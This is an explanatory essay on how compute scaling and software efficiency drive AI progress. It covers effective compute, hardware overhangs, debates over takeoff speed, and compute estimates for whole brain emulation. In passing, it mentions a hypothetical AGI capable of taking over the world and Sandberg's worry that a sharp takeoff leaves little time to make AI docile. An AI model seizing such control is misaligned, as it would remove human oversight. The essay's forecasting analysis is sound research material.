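# Hardware Scaling, Software Advances and the Speed of AI Takeoff

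## What counts as hardware progress, software progress and takeoff

Artificial intelligence (AI) improves in two main ways. Developers use more computing power, by buying more chips, switching to better ones or running them for longer. They also find better algorithms and training data, which let the same computing power produce a more capable system. People have long disagreed about which matters more, and the answer affects two forecasts. One is when AI will be able to do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, a level researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). The other is the speed of "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it.

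*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) describes an argument that several AI researchers and commentators had used to estimate when human-level AI will arrive. They argued that computer hardware keeps improving exponentially, so processing power beyond that of a human brain will become cheap within a few decades. Somebody will then probably write the software for human-level AI within another two decades, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. This conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that software will soon follow cheap hardware. If it does, the trend in chips gives a rough date. If good software depends on rare insights instead, human-level AI could arrive long after the hardware is sufficient, while chips go on improving. In a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg argued that an early arrival limited by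 hardware should bring a fairly gradual takeoff, while a late one limited by software should bring a sharp takeoff because of the "hardware overhang", the spare computing power that would exist by then.

To test claims like these, researchers need quantities they can measure. The ones now in use come from the way developers build language models.

### Training, running and scaling laws

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds text through the model, compares the model's prediction of each next token (a word or part of a word) with the actual token, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Running the finished model, called inference, computes outputs without changing the parameters. "Compute" means the amount of calculation used in training or inference, measured in floating-point operations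 (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a rule of thumb for the transformer, the design behind most current language models. To process one token, a model with N parameters performs about 2N operations, since each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. In training, the computer must also work backwards through the model to find out how to change each parameter, and that costs about twice as much again. Training on D tokens therefore takes, in total,

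C ≈ 6ND.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running it would take about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the same amount of compute could process about 6 trillion tokens. A developer that has enough compute to train such a model can therefore usually run a great many copies of it.

Kaplan and colleagues' main result was a scaling law, a regular relation between compute and performance. Their measure of performance was loss, which records how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In the general form that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives, with k for the constant,

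L(C) = L∞ + kC^(−α).

L∞ is a floor on the loss that no amount of compute removes, and k and α are positive numbers that researchers fit to experiments. Subtracting the floor and plotting the remaining loss against compute on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with slope −α. The original fit had no floor and an exponent of about 0.05 for a well-divided compute budget, which means that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. Each further 11 per cent reduction takes another tenfold increase, so steady improvement requires compute to grow exponentially. The slope varies between experimental settings, so *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

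Loss is also only a stand-in for what people want from AI. Developers now train models in two stages, first pretraining them on text, as above, and then using reinforcement learning to teach them skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage, but, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it does not depend on the second. To measure capability more broadly, researchers use composite scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests into one number. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this index, plotted against the logarithm of training compute, has looked close to a straight line across many orders of magnitude. This is what people mean when they say capability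 rises predictably with compute.

### Effective compute

Software has no natural unit, so researchers measure it by the compute it saves. Picture a graph with capability on the vertical axis and the logarithm of training compute on the horizontal one. Existing methods trace a rising line. A new innovation, say a better architecture or better-filtered training text, moves the line to the left: developers reach the same capability with less compute. If they now need a quarter of what they needed before, the efficiency gain is four. A developer who keeps the old budget can equally take the gain as extra capability, reaching a level that would have cost four times as much compute with the old methods. Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI explains the idea this way in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). It gives the identity

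E = A × C,

where C is physical compute, A is software efficiency relative to some reference date (when A = 1), and E is effective compute.

Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms add: log E = log A + log C. The growth rate of effective compute is therefore the growth rate of software efficiency plus the growth rate of physical compute, so long as all of them are logarithmic rates. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, divides physical compute once more, into the FLOP that a dollar buys and the dollars that developers spend:

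g(E) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars).

Suppose, for illustration, that in one year software efficiency doubles, a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute, and spending doubles. Effective compute becomes 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6 times as large. The percentage increases (100, 50 and 100) do not add up to the total increase of 500 per cent, but the numbers of doublings can be added: 1 + 0.58 + 1 = 2.58, and 2 to the power 2.58 is about 6. Hardware scaling includes both the growth in compute per dollar and the growth in spending, so a laboratory that buys twice as many identical chips has scaled its hardware even if chip technology has not improved.

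The identity is convenient, but A is hard to interpret. Its value is defined only relative to a chosen performance measure, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes about any definition of effective compute. An innovation may save a lot of compute on one test and little on another. A also combines improvements in algorithms with improvements in data. Many writers call all of it "algorithmic progress", but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that their estimates cannot separate better data from better use of the same data. It is safer to call the whole "software progress" and reserve "algorithmic progress" for the part that comes from methods.

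Measured efficiency can also improve without any advance in the frontier of AI capability. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique known as distillation, and the small model then reaches a given level of capability with far less compute of its own. This only works if the large model already exists. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists the difference between catching up with the frontier and advancing it among the limits of the concept. It also lists the difference between calculations that can be split across many chips and those that must run one after another, which extra chips do not speed up.

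The most awkward complication is that an innovation's efficiency gain can depend on scale. An innovation that moves the line on the graph to the left by the same distance everywhere has a single efficiency gain, but some innovations make the line steeper instead. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the single number with a function f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If f is constant, the identity holds as written. If f grows with C, the innovation is scale-dependent. It might reduce the compute needed by a factor of five for a university group and fifty for a large company, so a statement that "software improved fivefold" is incomplete without the compute budget. *GATE* still uses effective compute as a useful enough abstraction, which seems right for rough forecasts.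 Using effective compute becomes risky when the question is what software could do alone.

### Three meanings of "driven by"

When people say that AI progress is driven mainly by compute, or mainly by software, they may be talking about each input's share of past growth, what would have happened without the other input, or what is holding progress back now.

Dividing past growth between compute and software is an accounting exercise. If physical compute has grown a thousandfold and software efficiency tenfold, effective compute has grown ten-thousandfold, or four powers of ten. Physical compute supplied three of those four, so its share is three quarters. Ho and colleagues make this calculation for language models, and add a second one for loss, because loss does not fall in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. With the exponent of 0.05 from above, the tenfold software gain accounts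 for about 30 per cent of the fall in loss if it is counted before the compute gain, and about 21 per cent if counted after. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages over the possible orders and gives 25 per cent here.

A weakness of such accounts is that researchers seldom observe A directly. They usually take the improvement in capability, subtract what the growth in compute should have produced, and attribute the remainder to software, much as economists infer technological progress from output growth that labour and capital don't explain. Any error about compute or the scaling law ends up in the software term. Ho and colleagues also warn that larger models and better algorithms have tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

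Working out what would have happened otherwise requires a different kind of evidence. If A and C were independent, the accounting would be enough, and holding compute fixed in the example would still leave a tenfold gain. But compute did not stay fixed, so the historical record doesn't show what would have happened if it had. Ho of Epoch AI observes that the record doesn't even show what ten times the compute would have done for GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, with the techniques of its day.

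The input that limits progress now is the one that would speed it up most if developers had slightly more of it. Economists express this as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. Elasticities change as some inputs become plentiful and others scarce, so an input that contributed little to past growth can be the bottleneck today. Cunningham and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks in AI research: human labour, compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers, compute for training, and data.

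A deliberately extreme formula from the same paper makes the three claims come apart. In the notation used here,

capability = min(A, C) × C,

where min(A, C) is the smaller of the two. Better software helps in proportion, but only as long as there is enough compute to exploit it.

| Case | Software A | Compute C | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Both grow | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
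| Only software grows | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Only compute grows | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Without the extra compute there would have been no progress, but without the better software there would still have been a hundredfold gain. Compute is also the limit at the end of the period, when doubling C alone doubles capability and doubling A alone has no effect. The first two rows show only that compute and capability per unit of compute each rose a hundredfold, so an accounting based on those rows alone would give each input half the credit.

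The formula shows how software can be credited with a large share of progress even when that progress depends completely on compute, though nobody proposes it as a literal description of AI. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) stresses that research also depends on compute, because researchers need it to develop and check new methods. Freezing compute would therefore slow the discovery of algorithms as well as their use.

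The "only software grows" row may be too bleak. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large budgets because their budgets were growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if compute stayed scarce, researchers would look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Such methods exist. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) divides innovations into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones. In its tests, the compute-independent ones improved models at every scale tried, while the compute-dependent ones did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse. The "only compute grows" row is probably too generous. More capable AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more chips, so without software progress, spending on compute would likely have grown more slowly too.

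### Takeoff, intelligence explosion and brain emulation

Takeoff speed depends on the start and end points used to measure it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson starts earlier, when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020), and ends when it could automate all of them. This choice can change the apparent link between the date of takeoff and its speed. In Davidson's model, if AGI is easier to build, it tends to arrive sooner and with a faster takeoff, partly because less progress is needed. Sandberg expected a late takeoff to be the sharper one. The two claims are compatible because Davidson's measure ends at about the point where Sandberg's concern begins. Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* also separates the takeoff of capabilities from the takeoff of their impact,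 which regulation or scarce physical equipment could delay for years.

An intelligence explosion is accelerating AI progress that comes from AI improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people could design still better machines, and that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capability that reaches infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker case, in which progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Having AI do all the research does not guarantee even this weaker case, because new ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. A software intelligence explosion uses better software alone, with no additional chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software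 intelligence explosion be?* (2025) defines it as "a period of rapid AI progress due to AI improving AI software".

Whole brain emulation means running a detailed computer model of a particular scanned brain. Its builders would copy a working design instead of inventing one, so Sandberg called this route "hardware-dominated" and thought that work on scanning and neuroscience could bring it forward. It is a useful comparison for AGI, whose date may depend much more on new algorithms. Sandberg acknowledged that this contrast could fail if neuroscience turned out to be the bottleneck, because emulation would then also arrive late, with a hardware overhang.

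## Why a late software breakthrough would mean a faster takeoff

### The hardware argument and its weak step

The forecasts that Shulman and Sandberg examined in 2010 start from an estimate of how much computing a human brain does. In one of the best-known estimates, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the edge and motion detectors in the human retina with vision programs that do a similar job. He concluded in *Power and Presence* (1998) that the retina does the equivalent of about 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The whole brain is about 100,000 times larger, so he put it at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec extrapolated the trend in chips and predicted that cheap machines would reach this level in the 2020s. On this estimate they have, since a high-end graphics card now performs around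 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per second.

Moravec expected intelligent machines to follow closely behind the hardware, because AI programs had tended to improve at the same pace as researchers' computers. Others put less weight on hardware alone. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, expected the hardware for a roughly human-level machine to cost about $100,000 by 2005, but thought a general theory of problem solving might come any time between 1986 and 2035. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, made a case for expecting superhuman AI by about 2033 and looked to neuroscience for help with the software.

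In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg set the shared argument out in steps, with looser dates than in the paper:

1. Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of chips, will make processors as powerful as a human brain cheap by, say, 2040.
2. Once such processors are cheap, somebody will write the software for human-level AI within about three decades.
3. AI at that level will set off an intelligence explosion.

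The argument is that chips will become fast enough for human-level AI, which should then lead to an intelligence explosion by 2070. Sandberg found the forecast about chips quite plausible. He also thought the last step, from human-level AI to an explosion, had some merit, since people could copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and evolution did not design humans to be good at AI research. Critics such as Jaron Lanier, Douglas Hofstadter and David Chalmers had criticized the middle step, from fast chips to human-level AI. Having a fast processor doesn't mean knowing how to write a program that thinks.

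Sandberg and Shulman found a link between better hardware and progress in AI, though a weak one in many fields. Faster machines helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, and let researchers use larger datasets. Cheap computers also drew more clever people into computer science. But new software often brought bigger improvements than new hardware. Between 1970 and 2010, hardware capacity grew a billionfold and the number of people in computer science grew about twentyfold, but machine intelligence did not improve nearly as much.

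Sandberg argued that AI needs a series of inventions that people cannot hurry. The necessary insights are rare, and 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten. Researchers also have to design and run experiments and wait for the results before taking the next step. If this is right, progress should be slow, intermittent and hard to predict, whatever happens to the price of chips.

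Some of this evidence predates the scaling laws, which link the performance of language models to compute far more closely than any evidence available to Sandberg in 2010. But a scaling law describes how a particular method performs with more compute, and someone has to invent the method first. The transformer was introduced in 2017, after large amounts of computing power had been available for years.

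### What the last obstacle implies about speed

Shulman and Sandberg's own contribution was to ask how much spare computing power will exist on the day the first human-level AI runs.

Suppose hardware is the last obstacle to AGI. Researchers know roughly what program they want and are waiting for a machine that can run it. They will try as soon as anyone can barely afford to, probably on one of the world's largest computers, leaving little capacity for a second copy. More or faster copies have to wait until chips improve or factories make more of them. In this case AGI comes early, and the intelligence explosion at first grows only about as fast as Moore's law.

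Now suppose that software is the last obstacle. Chips surpass the brain and keep improving while researchers search for the missing ideas. By the time they find them, the hardware is much better than one human-level AI requires, so the hardware's owners can immediately run many copies, or faster or larger ones. AGI comes late, but the explosion can be sudden. Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute argued that if software is the bottleneck, the first AIs may be able to think far faster than humans, because a brain runs at a fixed rate while a program can be moved to any available machine (Salamon 2011).

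The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge anticipated part of this, although Shulman and Sandberg count him among those who used the hardware argument. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected software development to involve many false starts, so that intelligent machines would arrive only after hardware became "substantially more powerful than humans' natural equipment".

The size of this hardware overhang is easy to work out for a steady trend. Let T be the time in which the computing power that a dollar buys doubles, and let t be the delay between the date when the hardware for one human-level AI becomes affordable and the date when the software arrives. Then

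copies for the price of one = 2^(t/T).

If hardware price-performance doubles every 2.5 years and the software arrives ten years after the hardware is ready, price-performance will have doubled four times, and the budget that would have run one AI at the start of the delay can run 16. After a 20-year delay, it can run 256. If hardware were the last obstacle instead, the same budget would not run 16 copies until ten years after the first AGI.

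Sixteen copies are few compared with a research field of thousands of people. At this rate, the software would have to arrive about 33 years late for the overhang to reach 10,000 copies. An overhang from cheaper chips alone therefore needs a very long software delay to produce a sudden explosion, unless developers also spend much more on running the system than they did on the first copy, or a few fast AIs are worth much more than the same number of people.

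This argument is in some tension with Sandberg's account of why software advances slowly. If ten thousand human researchers cannot do in one year what a thousand do in ten, then ten thousand AI researchers may not manage it either. Faster thinking solves part of the problem, because an AI that thinks 16 times as fast as a person can do 16 years of thinking in one. But it doesn't make a slow experiment finish sooner, and adding chips doesn't always speed up a single chain of thought. For takeoff to be sharp, whatever slowed the human researchers must slow their AI successors much less.

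Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently that takeoff would be both late and smooth, but there seem to be at least two ways to do so. Chips could stop improving for decades, making AGI late because hardware would be the last obstacle. Or software could improve in many small steps, with developers using their spare hardware to exploit each one. People who expect a gradual takeoff today mostly rely on something like the second argument.

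More hardware can also help produce the software breakthrough. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which AGIs that learn slowly first make robots useful, and the robots then build enough industry to multiply the world's computing hardware a thousandfold by 2044–2050. Researchers find the algorithms for a software explosion before this expansion is complete, because the extra hardware speeds up their search. With a thousand times the hardware, each cycle of building and testing a new model would take a thousandth of the time, so breakthroughs that would have taken centuries would take months. This scenario is consistent with the hardware argument, since plentiful hardware eventually leads to the algorithms, but the takeoff is still late and sharp.

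Sandberg considered the late, sharp case the more dangerous one. Years of disappointing results would leave most societies unprepared, there would be little time to make the AI docile, and whoever built it first would gain so much that safety might suffer. Protective institutions would also be hard to maintain through a long period of little apparent progress. Deliberately slowing Moore's law would shrink the overhang, but he doubted anyone would want to.

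### The overhang that comes from training

Sandberg assumed that when hardware is the last obstacle, the first AI will use nearly all the computing power its makers can get. This assumption does not hold for deep learning, because training a large neural network on data takes far more computing power than running it.

Kaplan and colleagues' rules of thumb show by how much: about 6ND operations to train a model with N parameters on D tokens, and about 2N for each token it then produces. The number of tokens that the training compute could have produced is

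6ND / 2N = 3D.

The size of the model cancels out, so the ratio depends only on D, the amount of text the model learned from. If D is 15 trillion tokens, the compute that trained the model could then produce 45 trillion tokens. At ten tokens a second, which is faster than people usually talk, a single copy would need about 143,000 years to write them. If the training run lasted three months, the model's owner could use the same chips to run about 570,000 copies at once for the next three months.

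A developer who had spent everything on training the first AGI would thus already have the means to run a huge number of AGIs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* similarly concludes that soon after AI can do AI research, people will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today.

The figure of 143,000 years is an upper estimate in some respects. The 2N rule counts only arithmetic, but to produce each token a chip also has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and it can spend more time waiting for them than calculating. Developers reduce this waste by generating many streams of text at once, so that one reading of the parameters serves all of them. But each stream also needs its own memory, and longer streams need more. Hundreds of thousands of copies, each keeping track of a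 long project, could run out of memory well before they used all the chips' capacity for arithmetic.

Long reasoning could make a bigger difference. Many current models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, so ten tokens a second may be far too few to do a person's work. If the work takes 1,000 tokens a second, the 143,000 years fall to 1,430. Developers might even first reach AGI by letting a weaker model think for a very long time about each problem, which would make the first AGI expensive to run, much as Sandberg supposed. Copies of one model also tend to share its blind spots, so they are probably worth less than the same number of different people.

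Reinforcement learning, by contrast, raises the estimate. It adds to the cost of training without changing the finished model's cost per token, so the full training budget would pay for more than 3D tokens.

The ratio is large only because language models learn from so much text. Training a model that needed just a billion tokens would take as much compute as having it generate 3 billion tokens, which is less than ten years of output at ten tokens a second. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would therefore create hardly any overhang from training, and any large population of copies would have to run on computers built for other purposes.

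For AI that resembles today's models, an early takeoff no longer looks as soft as it did in 2010, but a late one should still be sharper because the two overhangs multiply. If the software for the 15-trillion-token model came ten years after the hardware, and hardware prices had halved every 2.5 years, the original training budget would buy about 2.3 million model-years (16 × 143,000). In an early takeoff, further growth would have to come from more chips or better software.

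### Byrnes and the missing algorithm

Some prominent researchers still think AGI requires new ideas. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, who denies that scaling language models will lead to human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the field has gone "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". If that research succeeds, the hardware overhang will consist of those computers.

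Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, develops this view furthest. Steven Byrnes studies how brain-like AI might work, and he believes that language models lack a fairly simple "core of intelligence". His main evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a largely uniform learning algorithm that starts from a random state. The instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and us. Yet people went on to invent farming, science and rockets without any change to that design. Despite decades of research, no one has worked out how the cortex makes this possible. Byrnes therefore argues that at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

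He expects the new algorithm to need very little hardware. He guesses that one consumer gaming card could run a human-level AI at human speed and even train it from scratch, although training might take many months. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what developers were using in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so this would be about 2 × 10²². Ten of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, which he considers a more realistic set-up, would finish the training in a little over three weeks at their rated speed. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford it, and he expects that the chips that exist by then could run hundreds of millions of such AIs.

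Even with cheap hardware, the takeoff would not be sharp if the algorithm took years to improve. Byrnes expects it to improve quickly. Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive that language models can't, he expects it to need zero to 30 person-years of further research, over zero to two years, to reach superintelligence. He contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, which he reads as assuming millions of person-years of research for the same step.

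His reason is that the two kinds of AI learn differently. A language model imitates human text, so it becomes useful quickly but has trouble getting beyond what people already know. An AI that learned as a brain does would have to start from nothing. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it superhuman after that takes very little. He thinks anything that could stop brain-like AI short of superintelligence would already have stopped it from becoming impressive.

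Unlike in the usual picture of an intelligence explosion, the takeoff Byrnes expects would be sharp even if AI did none of the research, because so little research would be left to do. AI that improved itself would only shorten an already brief period.

A simple core of intelligence could be so hard to find that nobody has found it yet, even though it would be very valuable. Byrnes admits that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with large profits at stake, but mentions Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases as ideas that could have come much earlier. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote in June 2025 and that might have an elegant proof.

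He assumes that language models will never reach superintelligence and deliberately does not defend this premise in the post. His hardware estimate depends on his views about what the brain computes, which he argues for elsewhere. Both are large assumptions, and a reader who rejects either will find the rest of the scenario much less likely.

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) considers a similar possibility but predicts a jump only if the new method is also much more efficient than the one it replaces. Alexander points out that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and that developers spent most of that time scaling up. Now that they have done so, a laboratory that found a new method in 2030 could quickly give it enough compute to train models the size of a human brain. This spare hardware would remove a delay. But he expects laboratories to look for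 a new method in earnest only when the old one stops working, and he thinks progress will most likely continue from that point at about the same rate.

### The case for gradual progress

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff. He counts a takeoff as gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a gradual takeoff in this sense would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he says that the disagreement is mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI. He expects weaker systems to have transformed the world by then.

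*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build it first. If a slightly worse AGI is almost as useful, its effects will come first too. The same reasoning applies to the overhang from training, which could let the first AGI run in 570,000 copies from the start. Christiano observes that if someone can raise the money to train an AGI capable of taking over the world, it would almost certainly have been profitable for someone else to raise half as much six months earlier and train one that merely transformed the world. That earlier system would also have had plenty of copies, so the number of AI workers would not jump from zero, and their quality would rise by steps.

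Competition makes the steps small. In a written debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the leap in computer Go that DeepMind made with AlphaGo. Christiano said such leaps happen when a problem passes from individual programmers to a large laboratory. He expected AGI to come from an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars in research. A project at the frontier of such an industry has few easy improvements left, because it or its rivals have already made them.

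Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of a sudden takeoff for many years, replied that small changes in a design can have very large effects. The chain reaction in a nuclear reactor dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, but grows exponentially if each leads to 1.001. Chimpanzees have most of our brain machinery but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Yudkowsky also described an overhang. Once somebody has a working artificial brain, a hundred times as many chips would give them a brain a hundred times as large, and it could run some of its thoughts ten thousand times as fast.

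On chimpanzees, Christiano replied that evolution never selected them for usefulness. Developers do try to make AI useful, so they should find the valuable abilities earlier, in cruder forms. This difference may make human evolution a poor guide to AI, but it doesn't show that crude forms of general intelligence exist or that they would be worth much. Yudkowsky's examples show that sharp thresholds occur in nature and technology, but not that AI research will meet one.

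Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, applied the gradualist argument to brain-like AI in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He argued that developers will have an inefficient version of the new algorithm before they have an efficient one. The inefficient version might need a thousand times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning to match top experts, and the big data centres built for language models could supply that. He therefore expects somebody to use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers might also combine early versions with language models, which would smooth the transition further.

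Greenblatt also doubted the comparison with AlphaZero. Chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability, and he estimated that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play in Go took roughly 30 to 300 times more compute. Byrnes answered that language models are like the older Go programs, and the new algorithm is like AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison suggests language models will automate a good deal of human work before the new algorithm overtakes them, which is hard to reconcile with superintelligence arriving in a world much like today's.

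In the same thread, one commenter argued that evolution proceeds by small steps that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many innovations that each have some value of their own. Another replied that engineers who copy a finished design may work out its parts in a different order from the one in which they first developed. The modern steam engine developed from cruder engines that worked, but someone who takes one apart and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

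### How large the last software jump would have to be

The identity E = A × C, in which effective compute is software efficiency times physical compute, makes this disagreement more exact. Suppose that training an AGI takes effective compute E\*, and that the leading developer has physical compute C. Just before the decisive invention its software efficiency is A₀, and A₀C is a little or a lot less than E\*. Just after, efficiency is A₁ and A₁C exceeds E\*. The developer now has

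A₁C / E\*

times as much compute as it needs to train the AGI. Because A₀C was less than E\*, this number must be smaller than A₁/A₀. The hardware overhang, measured in training runs, cannot be larger than the last jump in software efficiency.

If that jump is a doubling, the developer ends up with less than twice the compute it needs, no matter how long chips have been getting cheaper, because a large stock of chips would have let it build AGI earlier with worse software. A thousandfold overhang requires a jump of more than a thousandfold in one step. This bound excludes the additional overhang from training and assumes that the leading developer is willing to use its compute on the method.

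The bound does not apply to Shulman and Sandberg's argument if no amount of compute can make up for a missing idea. Software efficiency for building AGI is then effectively zero until someone has the idea, and the overhang can grow for as long as the search lasts. Byrnes believes that language models are missing such an idea. His argument also depends on the new algorithm being nearly useless until it is nearly complete, and on little work remaining at that point. Otherwise a laboratory with a large data centre would get an early version working first, as Greenblatt expects.

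The gradualist argument depends on large budgets compensating for inefficient software all the way up to AGI, on the inefficient versions being useful enough to attract money and customers, and on several groups being close enough together that none can make a thousandfold advance alone. Byrnes asks gradualists what would hold back a new kind of AI that was already impressive. Greenblatt suggests the work of closing the efficiency gap with the brain, followed by the supply of chips. Christiano has said that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds. A jump in research spending from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year would also bring him closer to Yudkowsky's view.

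Current progress is also a better test of Christiano's view than of Byrnes's. Christiano predicted in 2021 that coding assistants would go from nearly useless to greatly speeding up programming through steady improvement, and events could have contradicted him. Byrnes expects the decisive algorithm to look obscure until two years or less before superintelligence, so years of smooth progress in language models would not be evidence against his view.

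## Why brain emulation depends mainly on computing power

If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, researchers could get around the problem by copying a brain, which already works. They would have to learn what each part of the brain does, but not why the parts together are intelligent. Most of the remaining work would be microscopy and calculation, so emulation should depend on computing power much more than AGI does.

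### Copying without understanding

The standard plan for brain emulation came out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) borrows the word "emulation" from computing. A program that emulates an old games console reproduces what the console's processor and memory do at each step, so it can run the console's games without containing a description of any of them. A brain emulator would do the same with neurons. It would need a database of the brain's parts, including the shape of each neuron and the place, size and type of each connection (synapse), and rules for how each part changes from one moment to the next. Thinking should then follow without anyone having programmed it.

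A model that only matches a brain's outward behaviour is a simulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

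Sandberg and Bostrom divide brain emulation into scanning, translation and simulation. Scanning means preserving a dead brain, cutting it into very thin slices and imaging them. In translation, software traces the neurons through the images, finds the synapses and gives each part the numbers that govern its behaviour, such as the strength of a connection. Simulation means running the resulting model. The emulated person would also need a virtual body and surroundings, but simulating these should take a tiny fraction of the compute needed for the brain.

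The plan assumes that details below some level don't matter. Someone emulating a computer, for example, can ignore the electric currents in its wires and track only the bits. Turbulent fluids have no such level, and if brains don't either, emulation won't work. Sandberg and Bostrom also admit that builders would need some understanding of the brain to know which data to collect and how to tell whether a model is right.

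### What each level of detail costs

The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail for emulating a brain. Further down the list, a modeller needs less understanding and more computing power. At level 1, which Sandberg and Bostrom call "classic AI", the modeller has to know how a mind represents and processes information. At level 11, the modeller needs to understand only quantum physics, but the calculation may be impossible. Emulation therefore lets modellers substitute calculation for understanding, and the level of detail determines how much calculation they need.

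The table gives the compute needed to run one human brain in real time, and two estimates of the year in which $1 million would buy it. The earlier estimate extrapolates the trend in supercomputers, whose performance per dollar rose tenfold every 3.7 years. The later one uses the trend in ordinary computers, which took 6.4 years to improve by the same factor. Sandberg and Bostrom gave no compute estimates for levels 1, 2 and 11.

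| Level | What the model keeps track of | FLOP per second | Fast trend | Slow trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | Each neuron's firing and its synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Also chemical concentrations | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
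| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 |
| 9 | Also where in the cell the complexes are | 10³⁰ | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

These are rough multiplications. The level 5 figure is based on 10¹¹ neurons with 10,000 compartments each, or 10¹⁵ compartments in total. Each compartment takes about 1,000 operations per step, at 10,000 steps per second, which gives 10²² FLOP per second. The inputs listed for level 4 multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the figure in the table. Using that result would delay the dates by about four to six years.

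In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. The compute required varies ten-million-fold across those levels, which shifts the date by 45 years on the slow trend. So even if compute is the bottleneck, the date depends on which level emulation needs, and nobody knows that yet. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough.

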